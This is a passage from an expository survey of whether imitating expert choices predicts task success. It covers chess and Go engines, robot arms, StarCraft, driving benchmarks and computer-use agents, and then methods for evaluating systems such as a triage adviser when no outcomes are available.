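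The study tested whether the engine was responsible by comparing two versions trained on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The version without them barely improved on Maia-3. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's first choice failed tactically and the human avoided that move. This suggests that the strongest players avoided a tempting mistake by calculating, although players who have studied with engines might also recognise some of these moves.

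The results in Go make that second explanation less likely. Search evidence improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2% in log-loss but did not improve predictions of amateurs' moves. The improvement for professionals was about the same in games from 2014 and 2015, mostly before strong Go programs existed, as in games from 2025.

The top chess group contains only 105 people, but 91% of them became easier to predict. The study excluded computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, which together made up at least three-quarters of the raw data above a rating of 3000. Including them would have meant counting agreement with engines as agreement with people.

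Matilda uses Stockfish during play, so its playing strength is weak evidence of what a system can learn from expert moves. Its higher agreement with experts is also weak evidence, because the extra matches come from Stockfish's evaluation.

### The human-trained network in AlphaGo's search

AlphaGo's developers wanted strength, not human-like play, but they still used the human-trained network to guide the search. That network was rated 1,517 when it played its most probable moves without search. The complete program, which added search, fast simulated games and a network that estimated the winner, was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,077 when a simpler policy based on small patterns replaced the human-trained network.

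The copy trained further by self-play was the stronger player, but it guided AlphaGo's search less well than the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The self-play copy was still useful for judging positions, since a network trained to predict the winners of its games worked better in AlphaGo than one based on the human-trained network's play.

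The search formula shows why variety matters. AlphaGo set c to 5 and measured value from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. An untried move with a probability of 5% has a bonus of 0.5 after only four simulations. If the policy gives the move a probability of 0.1%, the bonus doesn't reach 0.5 until 10,000 simulations have passed through the position. A player without search loses nothing by giving a good second choice almost no probability. With search, however, the player may fail to examine that move when the first choice turns out to be wrong.

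Speed also matters when the network is used with search. Averaging over all eight orientations of the board slightly improved the play of AlphaGo's 256-filter network without search. With search, the same averaging cut that network's win rate against AlphaGo's standard 192-filter version from 55% to 5%. Each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 7, so the search could examine far fewer positions per move.

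Experiments by Miłosz and colleagues give some support to the explanation based on variety. In 71% of the chess puzzles that their original network failed, the right move was its second choice, where a search could easily have found it. They then trained the network by self-play without any penalty for narrowing its choices. Its greedy play stayed about as strong, and it solved slightly more puzzles. But for positions with a forced checkmate in five moves, the typical probability of sampling the whole winning line fell to 7% of its original value. They didn't test these networks as guides for a search, and the original network had learned from Leela's search rather than from people.

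## Imitation error and task success in robots, driving, StarCraft and computer use

Robots, driving systems and computer-use agents also learn from recorded human choices, and their developers, like the builders of Go networks, need to know whether matching the expert means doing the task well. For continuous actions such as steering, researchers usually measure error, the distance from the expert's action, instead of counting matches. Among systems of the same kind, those with lower error usually do better at the task. Error predicts success much less reliably across different kinds of system, and in some studies the system with the lowest error is among the worst at the task.

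### A robot arm that picks up a ball

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compares policies' error on held-out demonstrations with their success on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball lying with two red ones and drop it in a basket. People steered the arm remotely to produce 225 demonstrations. Cowling set 25 aside for testing and trained policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or all 200 of the rest.

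Cowling trained four types of policy. ACT predicts a sequence of movements directly, while Diffusion Policy produces one by refining random noise. SmolVLA and π0.5 use a similar refining process but start from pretrained networks. Cowling also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on demonstrations trimmed to remove the idle moments before the person starts to move.

The study covers 82 trained networks and 930 trials on the arm, usually ten per network. The error is the distance between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions, averaged over the steps the arm would carry out before planning again. The table shows rank correlations between this error and success. A negative correlation means that lower error goes with more success.

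| Policy | Observed correlation | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among networks trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The second column shows that the error adds almost nothing to a count of the demonstrations as a predictor of success. The first column looks encouraging because more demonstrations both lower the error and make the arm more successful. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100.

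None of the correlations is distinguishable from zero among networks trained on the same demonstrations. These networks differ only in their random seed, which sets things like their starting weights. But ten trials are too few to detect small differences between seeds, because the standard error of a success rate near 50% is then about 16 percentage points.

With 200 demonstrations, policy types with higher error tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success across the table's five rows. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

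With only five rows, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. Cowling also scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24. Predictions get worse further into the future, so the longer span probably accounts for part of ACT's higher error.

Comparing SmolVLA with π0.5 is fairer because both plan 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%.

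### The arm that never starts

Most of that difference comes from trials in which the arm never left its resting position, the most common failure in the study. This happened in 96% of trials for untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% for SmolVLA and 9% for trimmed Diffusion Policy, but never with ACT or π0.5.

Testing on held-out demonstrations can't reveal that a policy will never start moving, because the person in them always moved. The most similar frames are the idle ones at the start of an untrimmed recording, where the correct prediction is to keep still. A policy that never starts therefore scores well on those frames, and its score doesn't suffer on later frames because the arm is already moving in them.

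In paired comparisons, trimming the demonstrations raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. The held-out error was slightly worse for the trimmed version, although the two versions had different test frames.

In trials where SmolVLA's arm started moving, the correlation between error and success was −0.81, so networks with lower error tended to succeed more often. The correlation between error and how often the arm started was only −0.18. When the arm moved, SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded about equally often (71% and 73%), as their similar errors would suggest. The −0.81 correlation was again calculated across networks trained on different amounts of data, so the number of demonstrations might predict success in these trials just as well.

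Four SmolVLA networks trained on the same 200 demonstrations started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although their errors differed by about 1%. The room was also dimmer during the trials than during the recordings. The same untrimmed Diffusion Policy networks started in 2 of 50 trials in this dimmer light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Error on a held-out set recorded under the original lighting doesn't measure how a policy reacts to that change.

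All of these results come from one task, one arm and one laboratory, and Cowling calls the work a detailed case study. The exact correlations may not carry over to other robots. The reason demonstrations hide the failure to start applies to any recordings in which the expert always acts.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers save many versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and then have to choose one. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had earlier found that held-out loss is a poor way to choose. They trained robot arms on tasks such as placing a can in a bin or fitting a square nut onto a rod, and tested the checkpoints in simulation. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss and the final checkpoint both had success rates 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than the best checkpoint,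 where 100% lower means never succeeding.

Noise may partly explain the smaller drops, but it can't explain those close to 100%. The team tested each checkpoint in 50 trials and, in many experiments, compared 40 checkpoints. If all 40 had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score would still be about 65% by chance.

The loss has another problem for some newer policies, such as Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, which learn by removing noise that the training program has added to demonstrations. Their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level, rather than how good their final action is. In Cowling's study, their held-out loss typically rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of their actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

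A developer who stopped training when the loss was lowest would have chosen the first checkpoint every time, after 10% of the training, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. Action error therefore looks like the better guide for these policies, but Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the arm, so it is unknown whether the checkpoint with the lowest action error would be the most successful. This explanation also doesn't account for the earlier results of Mandlekar and colleagues, whose policies did not use diffusion.

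### Learning from the same StarCraft games with and without results

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained several programs on the same 1.4 million human games. The records include the winner, so they can be used for both imitation and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded results without playing new games.

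The imitation program learned to predict the players' actions. It also received the player's rating as an input, which the team set to the highest value during play. The main alternative, offline actor-critic, began as a copy of the imitation program. A separate part of the system learned to estimate, from any situation, who would win if the human players continued. Training then made recorded actions more probable if this estimate rose afterwards and less probable if it fell. This training changed only the choice of action type and its timing. The imitation program still chose other details, such as which units to move.

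The programs played against a fixed set of opponents. A program's robustness is its lowest win rate against any of these opponents. The game's built-in bot has a fixed Elo rating of 1000.

| Program | Robustness | Elo | Wins against the built-in bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 25% | 1380 | 88% |
| Imitation, then further training on top players' wins | 36% | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 43% | 1548 | 98% |

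The offline actor-critic's lead of 168 Elo over imitation corresponds to an expected score of about 72% in games between them. Both programs beat the built-in bot most of the time, so games against it don't show this lead clearly, but the difference in robustness is large.

Choosing better examples gave more than half of the same improvement. The program in the second row trained on all the games first and then on about 22,000 recordings of wins by players rated above 6200. This is still imitation, but selecting the recordings required knowing the games' results. A program trained only on strong players' games from the start beat the bot 65% of the time, compared with 84% for one trained on all the games under the same conditions. It did worse because there were too few games by strong players.

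The study also includes a case where better prediction went with weaker play. An imitation program with a type of memory called an LSTM finished training with a lower log-loss than one without memory, but won only 70% of its games against the bot, compared with 84% for the program without memory. A program with a more modern form of memory did about as well as the one without, and better after twice as much training. The team trained only one program for each setting, so part of these differences could be due to chance.

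### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

In an open-loop driving test, the system predicts what to do at moments from recorded drives, and its predictions have no effect on what comes next. In a closed-loop test, it controls the car, usually in a simulator, and has to continue from wherever its driving has taken it. Open-loop tests are repeatable and need few resources. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, however, that they can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes.

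Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images by imitating an automated expert. They compared the networks' steering error on recorded drives with their success in completing trips through an unfamiliar simulated town. The correlation had a strength of only 0.39, but the team calculated it on the half of the results with the lowest error, and narrowing the range this way tends to weaken a correlation.

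Two of the networks had similar steering errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one. The second network could drive straight but turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Turns take up little of a recording, so a large error during a turn hardly changes the average error.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test included images from cameras on the expert's car facing 30 degrees to the left and right, which show roughly what a driver would see after veering off course. Counting only whether the network chose left, right or straight ahead also raised the correlation, to 0.65, even with the forward camera alone.

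*When the planner with the best forecast drives worst*

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found an even larger conflict on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. Its closed-loop score measures driving outcomes such as collisions, progress and staying on the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The closed-loop scores below come from tests in which other traffic reacts to the car.

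| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation between the two scores in this table is −0.77. IDM, a simple set of rules more than twenty years old, had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every learned planner. In one example, it drove safely but took a different lane from the human driver, which sharply lowered its open-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly but drifted off the road when it had to drive.

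Dauner and colleagues then showed that a planner can double its open-loop score without driving any differently. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan to move the car. They kept the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and used a learned forecast to adjust the rest. The open-loop score rose from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

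This benchmark probably exaggerates the conflict, because an eight-second forecast penalises many good choices. The team recommends testing agreement with human drivers over about two seconds instead.

### Whether newer driving tests close the gap

The driving benchmark NAVSIM scores a plan made from a recorded moment, using rules instead of the plan's distance from the human's path. It multiplies two checks, for collisions and for leaving the road, by a weighted average of progress, comfort and time to a possible collision. The result is a reference score, not a measure of agreement with the human driver, even though the system never drives.

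In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems that had also driven in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Across seven systems, distance from the human's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, too weak to distinguish from chance. NAVSIM's score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems.

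The correlation is that high partly because three systems were the weakest on both benchmarks. Among the other five, it is only 0.6. SafeDrive, for example, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which avoids collisions but earns penalties for going too slowly.

Waymo researchers found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as they added data and computing power to one family of networks. The relationship did not hold across different designs. This resembles the results for Go, where agreement with expert moves ranked networks well if they differed only in size.

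A driving system can score well on NAVSIM and still fail at many turns. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving systems on 269 turns in three realistic simulators. On NAVSIM, four of the systems planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. When they had to drive, they passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the system and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%.

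The car usually failed by leaving the road, hitting something beside it or not taking the turn, and most failures had little to do with traffic. On one simulator, four systems passed 33% to 56% of turns but 87% to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road.

The team looked for the cause by slightly changing the car's direction or position. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered a junction made three systems fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, but only when it was rotated towards one particular side. Moving it sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Correcting each plan for the car's error in direction let the car pass 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with only 3 when the same correction was applied towards a randomly chosen side.

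These errors can grow once the system is driving, because the recordings it learned from rarely start with the car pointed slightly the wrong way. Inside junctions, one system's plans strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path in 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and in 12% when it drove itself.

Gao and colleagues also trained a lane-keeping system to turn. Training on recorded drives raised the share of turns it passed in one simulator from 19% to 51%, and further training with DAgger raised it to 76%. The system passed more turns than the others in two of the three simulators, but it had an advantage in one of those two because it had trained there. On the NAVSIM benchmark, however, three of the four systems with a comparable score ranked above it.

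Closed-loop results don't transfer perfectly either. In the same study, systems passed 64% of turns on average in the simulator their developers had used and 36% in the other two. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator's physics, the software that turns plans into steering, and chance. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score depends mainly on details of how the benchmark calculates it. Closed-loop tests come closer than imitation error to measuring how well a system drives, but developers still need more than one.

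### Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent looks at a screen and chooses clicks and keystrokes to carry out a request, such as adding a table to a slide. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recordings of people doing such tasks, then measured both step agreement and task completion. They measured step agreement on 100 held-out Windows and macOS tasks by comparing each proposed action with the recorded one, allowing some alternatives. To measure task completion, they had the agents attempt tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 369 tasks, with up to 100 steps for each. The table lists the systems that have both results.

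| System | Step agreement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 26.6% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.9% |

The models rank in nearly the same order by steps matched as by tasks completed, but the gaps between them differ greatly in size. OpenAI CUA's rate of matching people's steps was 6 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, and it completed six times as many tasks. OpenCUA-7B matched more steps than OpenAI CUA but completed fewer tasks. That reversal could be due to chance, since each completion rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

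The OpenCUA systems also had an advantage in the agreement test because they had trained on the same kind of recordings. The two benchmarks use different operating systems. All these results are from 2025. The same study lists a stronger system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 61.4% of tasks, but gives no step agreement for it.

Differences in how well agents recognise that they have finished and stop may help explain the reversal. OpenCUA-7B matched people on 44.3% of stopping decisions, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI CUA. Stopping happens once per task, and the recorded tasks average 18.6 steps, so closing that gap would raise OpenCUA-7B's step agreement by only about two points. But stopping can't be the whole explanation, because OpenCUA-32B completed the most tasks while matching people on only 55.7% of these decisions.

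Many other mismatches do no harm. If every mismatch ruined a task and mismatches were independent, a system with 79.1% agreement would complete only about 1% of tasks with 18.6 steps, but OpenCUA-32B completed about a third of the OSWorld tasks. Agents can correct some mistakes, and tasks can often be done in more than one way. To reopen a closed browser tab, for instance, one of the OpenCUA agents sometimes pressed a keyboard shortcut and sometimes used the history menu. But in other tasks, an otherwise correct attempt failed because the agent didn't click "Save".

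A stricter offline test counts a task as successful only if the agent matches the whole recorded path. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) calls this a lower limit on true success, because it rejects every other valid path. The survey cites an agent that completed 12% of tasks by this measure but 36% when it used live websites and people judged the results.

A step agreement of 79% can therefore make an agent look more dependable than it is, while whole-path agreement, which requires every step to match, can make it look less dependable than it is.

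### Which patterns recur

In driving, robotics and computer use, a few moments decide whether an attempt succeeds, and an average over all recorded moments gives them little weight. These moments were the first movement for the robot arm, the turn at a junction for cars, and a click on "Save" or the decision to stop for computer-use agents. The StarCraft study did not break down its results this way.

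Recordings can also leave out the situations in which a system fails. This was clearest for the robot arm that stayed at rest and for cars that entered a junction at a slight angle. The StarCraft records contain many more mistakes and recoveries because they come from players of varied skill. OpenCUA deliberately accepted demonstrations with errors and added written explanations of them, so that its agents could learn to notice and correct their own mistakes.

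Memory improved task performance in some fields and worsened it in others. In StarCraft, one form of memory improved prediction but led to fewer wins. On nuPlan, giving a simple planner the car's recent movements raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Mandlekar and colleagues found that memory helped with robot arms. When two simulated arms had to pass a hammer between them, a policy with memory succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 17% for one without. People steering a robot may act on what they did a moment ago as well as on what they see, and a policy without memory can't reproduce that.

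Learning from results also helped in some settings but not in others. In StarCraft, offline actor-critic clearly improved on imitation, but several other offline methods in the same study did no better than imitation, and one never beat the built-in bot. In the robot study, two widely used offline reinforcement-learning methods did worse than plain imitation on nearly all the human demonstrations. They did worse even on a set designed to make good and bad demonstrations easy to tell apart, in which each starting position had one demonstration that placed the can in the bin and one that threw it outside. After training on this set, plain imitation succeeded in 64% of trials, and the two reinforcement-learning methods in 45% and 6%.

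## Judging a system when no outcome can be observed

In games, driving and robotics, researchers can check whether systems that agree with experts also get good results, but in many other fields they cannot. A hospital may have records of thousands of decisions by senior doctors without knowing how each patient would have fared under a different decision, and medicine has no equivalent of a chess engine to measure how serious each mistake was. Evaluators then need a substitute for the missing score. Most of the evidence for such substitutes comes from tasks where researchers had a score and hid it until the end, so using them elsewhere assumes that the new task works similarly.

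### Choosing between versions without a reward

Developers train many versions of an imitator with different settings, such as the size of the network, and have to pick one. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers usually keep the version that earns the most reward, although imitation is meant for tasks where no reward is available. Hussenot and colleagues tested several ways of choosing a version without using the reward.

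The tests used nine simulated tasks. In five, a body had to walk, run or hop, and in the other four, a robot hand had to do things like open a door or hammer a nail. For each task and each of three learning methods, the team trained 500 policies, using 100 combinations of settings with five random seeds each. They then simulated a developer who tries 25 combinations, keeps the policy that scores best on a substitute measure for reward, and only afterwards finds out its reward. They repeated this simulation 100 times.

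| Stand-in | What it measures | Does the policy have to act? | How well it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | Distance from the demonstrator's actions in recorded situations | No | Worse than state divergence, but sometimes at least 75% of the demonstrator's reward |
| State divergence | Distance between the situations the policy reaches and those in the demonstrations | Yes | Best for all three methods, with rewards close to the demonstrator's |
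| Random network distillation | How familiar the policy's situations look to a network trained on the demonstrations | Yes | Good for the moving bodies, weaker for the hand |
| Imitation return | A reward function that some methods learn from the demonstrations | Yes | Usually worse than action error |

State divergence is the smallest average distance by which the situations a policy encounters would have to shift to match those the demonstrator encountered. Suppose a demonstrator's car is 0, 0 and 1 metres from the centre of the lane at three moments, and the policy's car is 0, 1 and 3 metres away. The best matching shifts the points by 0, 1 and 2 metres, so the divergence is 1 metre. Measuring it requires running the policy, but nobody has to judge the driving. This measure would immediately detect a robot arm that never starts moving, which error on held-out demonstrations can't do.

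Action error has its own bias, because plain imitation trains directly on it. When the simulated developer also had to choose a learning method, action error favoured plain imitation even where another method earned more reward.

Choosing settings on a similar task that has a reward worked less well than choosing them by state divergence. Adversarial imitation trains a second network to distinguish the policy from the demonstrator. On a door-opening task, adversarial imitation reached 104% of the demonstrator's level when its settings were chosen on that task, but only 8% when they were chosen on a hopping task. Plain imitation was less sensitive and reached 101% with the hopping task's settings.

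These results probably make state divergence look better than it is. In the five movement tasks, the demonstrator was a program trained on the reward, so a policy that stayed close to it was likely to earn a high reward. The situations were also short lists of numbers rather than camera images. Hussenot and colleagues leave flawed demonstrators and images as open problems. A policy that improved on the expert's approach would look worse by this measure, as a self-taught Go program might if it steered games into positions that people rarely reach.

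### Comparing the system with a second expert

A system's rate of agreement with experts is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which experts agree with each other. Measuring the second rate requires several experts to decide the same held-out cases independently. A system that falls well short of it is probably missing something the experts all use. Matching or exceeding it is weaker evidence about the system's skill, because a good predictor can match experts more often than they match each other without being more skilled than they are.

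Both rates also include agreement by chance. Suppose 70% of patients in a clinic are routine, 20% urgent and 10% in need of immediate care. Two clinicians who assigned these levels at random in the same proportions would agree 54% of the time, and a system that called everyone routine would match a clinician 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

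Two clinicians who agree on 80% of patients, when 54% agreement is expected by chance, have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 0.57. The system that calls every patient routine has a kappa of 0.

Experts can also mark which disagreements matter, since a system that disagrees with experts less often may still make more dangerous choices. Reviewers should see the system's choice and the expert's without being told which is which, because sometimes the recorded expert made the mistake. They should also see a sample of cases where the system and the expert agreed, or the review will miss errors that both made. Even then, the marks are opinions, like Tesauro's grades for backgammon moves. If the reviewers share a misconception with the experts in the training data, they will approve choices based on it.

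### Measuring error at the moments that matter

Reviewing individual errors takes time, so robotics researchers have looked for automatic ways to give decisive moments more weight. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to mark the intervals in video of each held-out demonstration when the robot handles an object, lines up with a target or does something difficult or risky. They measured error only in those intervals. They also combined overlapping predictions, as the robot would when running, and allowed for movements that came slightly early or late.

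Across 27 policies in a simulator, error measured with this method had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for plain error. The policy with the lowest critical-interval error was also the most successful, while the policy with the lowest plain error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often. Measuring error only in critical intervals, without the other two changes, gave a correlation of −0.78, about two-thirds of the improvement.

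In Cowling's study of a robot arm, plain error and failures both fell as the number of demonstrations grew, but that pattern isn't dependable. Huang and colleagues tested several policies, including five that differed in the amount of training data. Plain error ranked those five almost exactly backwards (+0.90), while the new measure ranked them mostly correctly (−0.70).

The measure worked less well when different people recorded the held-out demonstrations and the training data. In one such test, a real robot had to pull out a plug in unfamiliar surroundings, and the correlation was +0.40 when it should have been negative. That test compared only four policies, but the problem is plausible, since a policy can look wrong simply because it learned from people with a different style.

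Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, use differences between demonstrations to decide how much deviation to allow. For each recorded situation, their method finds similar situations in successful demonstrations and measures how much the actions differed. This gives a tolerance, η. An action within the tolerance scores 1, and an action at a larger distance δ from the recorded one scores

exp(−(δ/η − 1)).

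An action at twice the tolerance scores 0.37. The method keeps a running product of the scores and averages it over all steps. If a policy makes one such error in a ten-step task and is otherwise within tolerance, its final score is 0.49 when the error comes at step 3 and 0.87 when it comes at step 9. Early errors lower the final score more because the policy may never reach the later recorded situations.

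On eight simulated tasks, the rank correlation between this score and success across checkpoints was 0.83. Held-out loss and plain action error, both scored so that higher is better, had correlations of 0.52 and −0.22. The new score's advantage also held in 1,800 trials on real robot arms. In another test, the team added noise to a policy in two ways that each changed its plain error by about 2.5%. Noise spread over the whole task lowered the success rate by 4 points and the new score by 1%. Noise concentrated where the robot aligns a lid with a box lowered the success rate by 40 points and the new score by 53%.

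The method works best when its settings are adjusted for each task. With the same settings for every task, the average correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The lower figure is probably the better guide where no outcomes exist, because a developer would have no success rates to tune against. The method also requires demonstrations that are known to have succeeded. Differences between experts are an imperfect guide to what is safe, because if all the experts make the same mistake, the method will allow only small deviations from it.

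Neither method is likely to detect a failure that the recordings leave out. To test for the arm that never starts, Cowling proposes showing the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet reported whether this check predicts failures on the robot. In other domains, experts can similarly write test cases for expected failures that are missing from the records.

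### Estimating strength from the moves

Another approach is to judge skill from a player's moves without an engine or the results of the games. In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) trained a network to give each move in a Go game a strength score. The network learned from groups of moves by players of different ranks to give stronger players higher average scores. To estimate a player's rank, they averaged the scores over that player's games and found the rank with the closest average.

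The network identified the correct rank out of 11 more than 80% of the time when given 15 games. With 100 games its accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 49% for an earlier method. With a single game, it came within one rank nearly 80% of the time. In chess, with ratings divided into 200-point bands, it needed 26 games to reach 80% accuracy.

The network was trained on 495,000 games by ranked players. Ranks are based on game results, so the method still needs outcomes for training, though not for testing. It can work with less ranking information, since a version trained only on the highest and lowest ranks still reached 80% accuracy from 38 games. But the method won't work in a field with no reliable ranking. A hospital could rank clinicians by years of experience, but the network would then measure how closely a system's decisions resemble those of experienced clinicians, not how good the decisions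 are.

The estimates probably would not hold for a system that plays unlike people. Chen and colleagues used their network to guide a search towards moves of a chosen rank. The first version identified human players' ranks very well but failed to guide the search properly. Programs set to ranks from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan all won 6% of their games or fewer against the same opponent, because the search considered moves that people rarely play and the network misjudged them. The team then added random legal moves to the training data as an extra, lowest rank. With this change, the win rate increased with the rank setting, from 4% at the lowest to about 74% at the highest.

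The random moves solved that problem, but they may have taught the network to treat unfamiliar moves as weak. It could then underrate a good new idea, such as the backgammon opening that TD-Gammon introduced. The network also cannot assign a rank above 9 dan.

A network that estimates playing strength from moves could overrate an imitator. Maddison and colleagues' Go network matched expert moves about as often as a 6-dan player did but was probably hundreds of Elo points weaker. If most of an imitator's moves look like a strong player's, a few losing blunders may hardly change its average score. Before relying on the estimate, an evaluator should test the estimating network on programs of known strength that learned in the same way as the system being evaluated.

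### Blind comparison with a colleague's work

Experts can also compare the system's work with a colleague's without knowing which is which. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested AI models this way on professional work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and each task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then received the request and source files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A single comparison took more than an hour. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, each model made three attempts, and three experts graded each attempt.

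In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with the human expert's work. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These general models were trained on far more than expert choices, so their scores are not evidence about imitation, but the test design would work equally well for a model trained to imitate experts.

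Ties count in the model's favour, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model equals the experts. If judges call a fifth of comparisons ties, a model exactly as good as the experts scores 60%. GPT-5.5's result is still clear, since it lost only about 15% of its comparisons.

Unreliable judging also pulls scores towards 50%, which makes a weak system look closer to the experts than it is. In the original study, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Suppose one piece of work in each comparison is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability p. Two judges then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 71% when p is about 0.82. A system that does better work than the expert in only 20% of tasks would win 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18, or 31%, of its comparisons.

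Adding judges can reduce random error but not a bias they share. Judges may miss a mistake in a polished document, or reject a good choice because it is unfamiliar. An evaluator can test for missed mistakes by planting known errors in some of the work and counting how many the judges find. A bias against unfamiliar choices is harder to account for, though asking judges to explain their preferences may reveal when they object only to novelty.

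Blinding can also fail. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but some models had recognisable styles, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. When they instructed GPT-5 to check its work and formatting more carefully, its win rate rose by five points. Better presentation may explain part of that gain, although presentation is a legitimate part of many of these jobs.

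AI judges are faster and cheaper than human experts, but agreement among them doesn't prove they are right, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes. In the original study, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, about as often as the human experts had.

### A plan for a triage adviser

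Suppose a hospital wants a system that advises on triage, the decision about how urgently each patient needs care. The hospital has records of 30,000 triage decisions by senior clinicians, who classed 70% of cases as routine, 20% as urgent and 10% as immediate. The records include what happened to the patients, but the decisions affected those outcomes. A patient who recovered after immediate treatment might have died if made to wait, or might have recovered anyway.

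The evaluator should first keep the most recent months for testing and leave out of the test set any patients who also appear in the training data. The inputs must not include anything that staff entered after the decision, such as the room they assigned, because it could reveal the answer.

Next, three senior clinicians independently decide 300 randomly chosen test cases, which measures how often they agree with each other and with the system. Only about 30 of those cases will be immediate, too few to test for missed emergencies. If a system makes no errors in n random cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, or 10% for 30 cases. The evaluator should add 300 cases that clinicians had classed as immediate, which would lower the limit to about 1%. Clinicians could also write cases about serious conditions that look harmless at first, since the original decisions may have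 missed some of those.

Reviewers would then examine the disagreements, without knowing which choice came from the system, and a sample of the agreements. Clinicians from another hospital could compare the system's written advice with a colleague's in the same format, with some planted errors. Finally, the system should make recommendations for new patients for several weeks, with the recommendations hidden from staff.

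Some results should prompt further checks:

| Result | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The system matches clinicians far more often than they match each other | An input reveals the decision | Remove or change inputs one at a time |
| Agreement drops on new patients | The system learned habits or conditions that have since changed | Compare results by month, shift and clinician |
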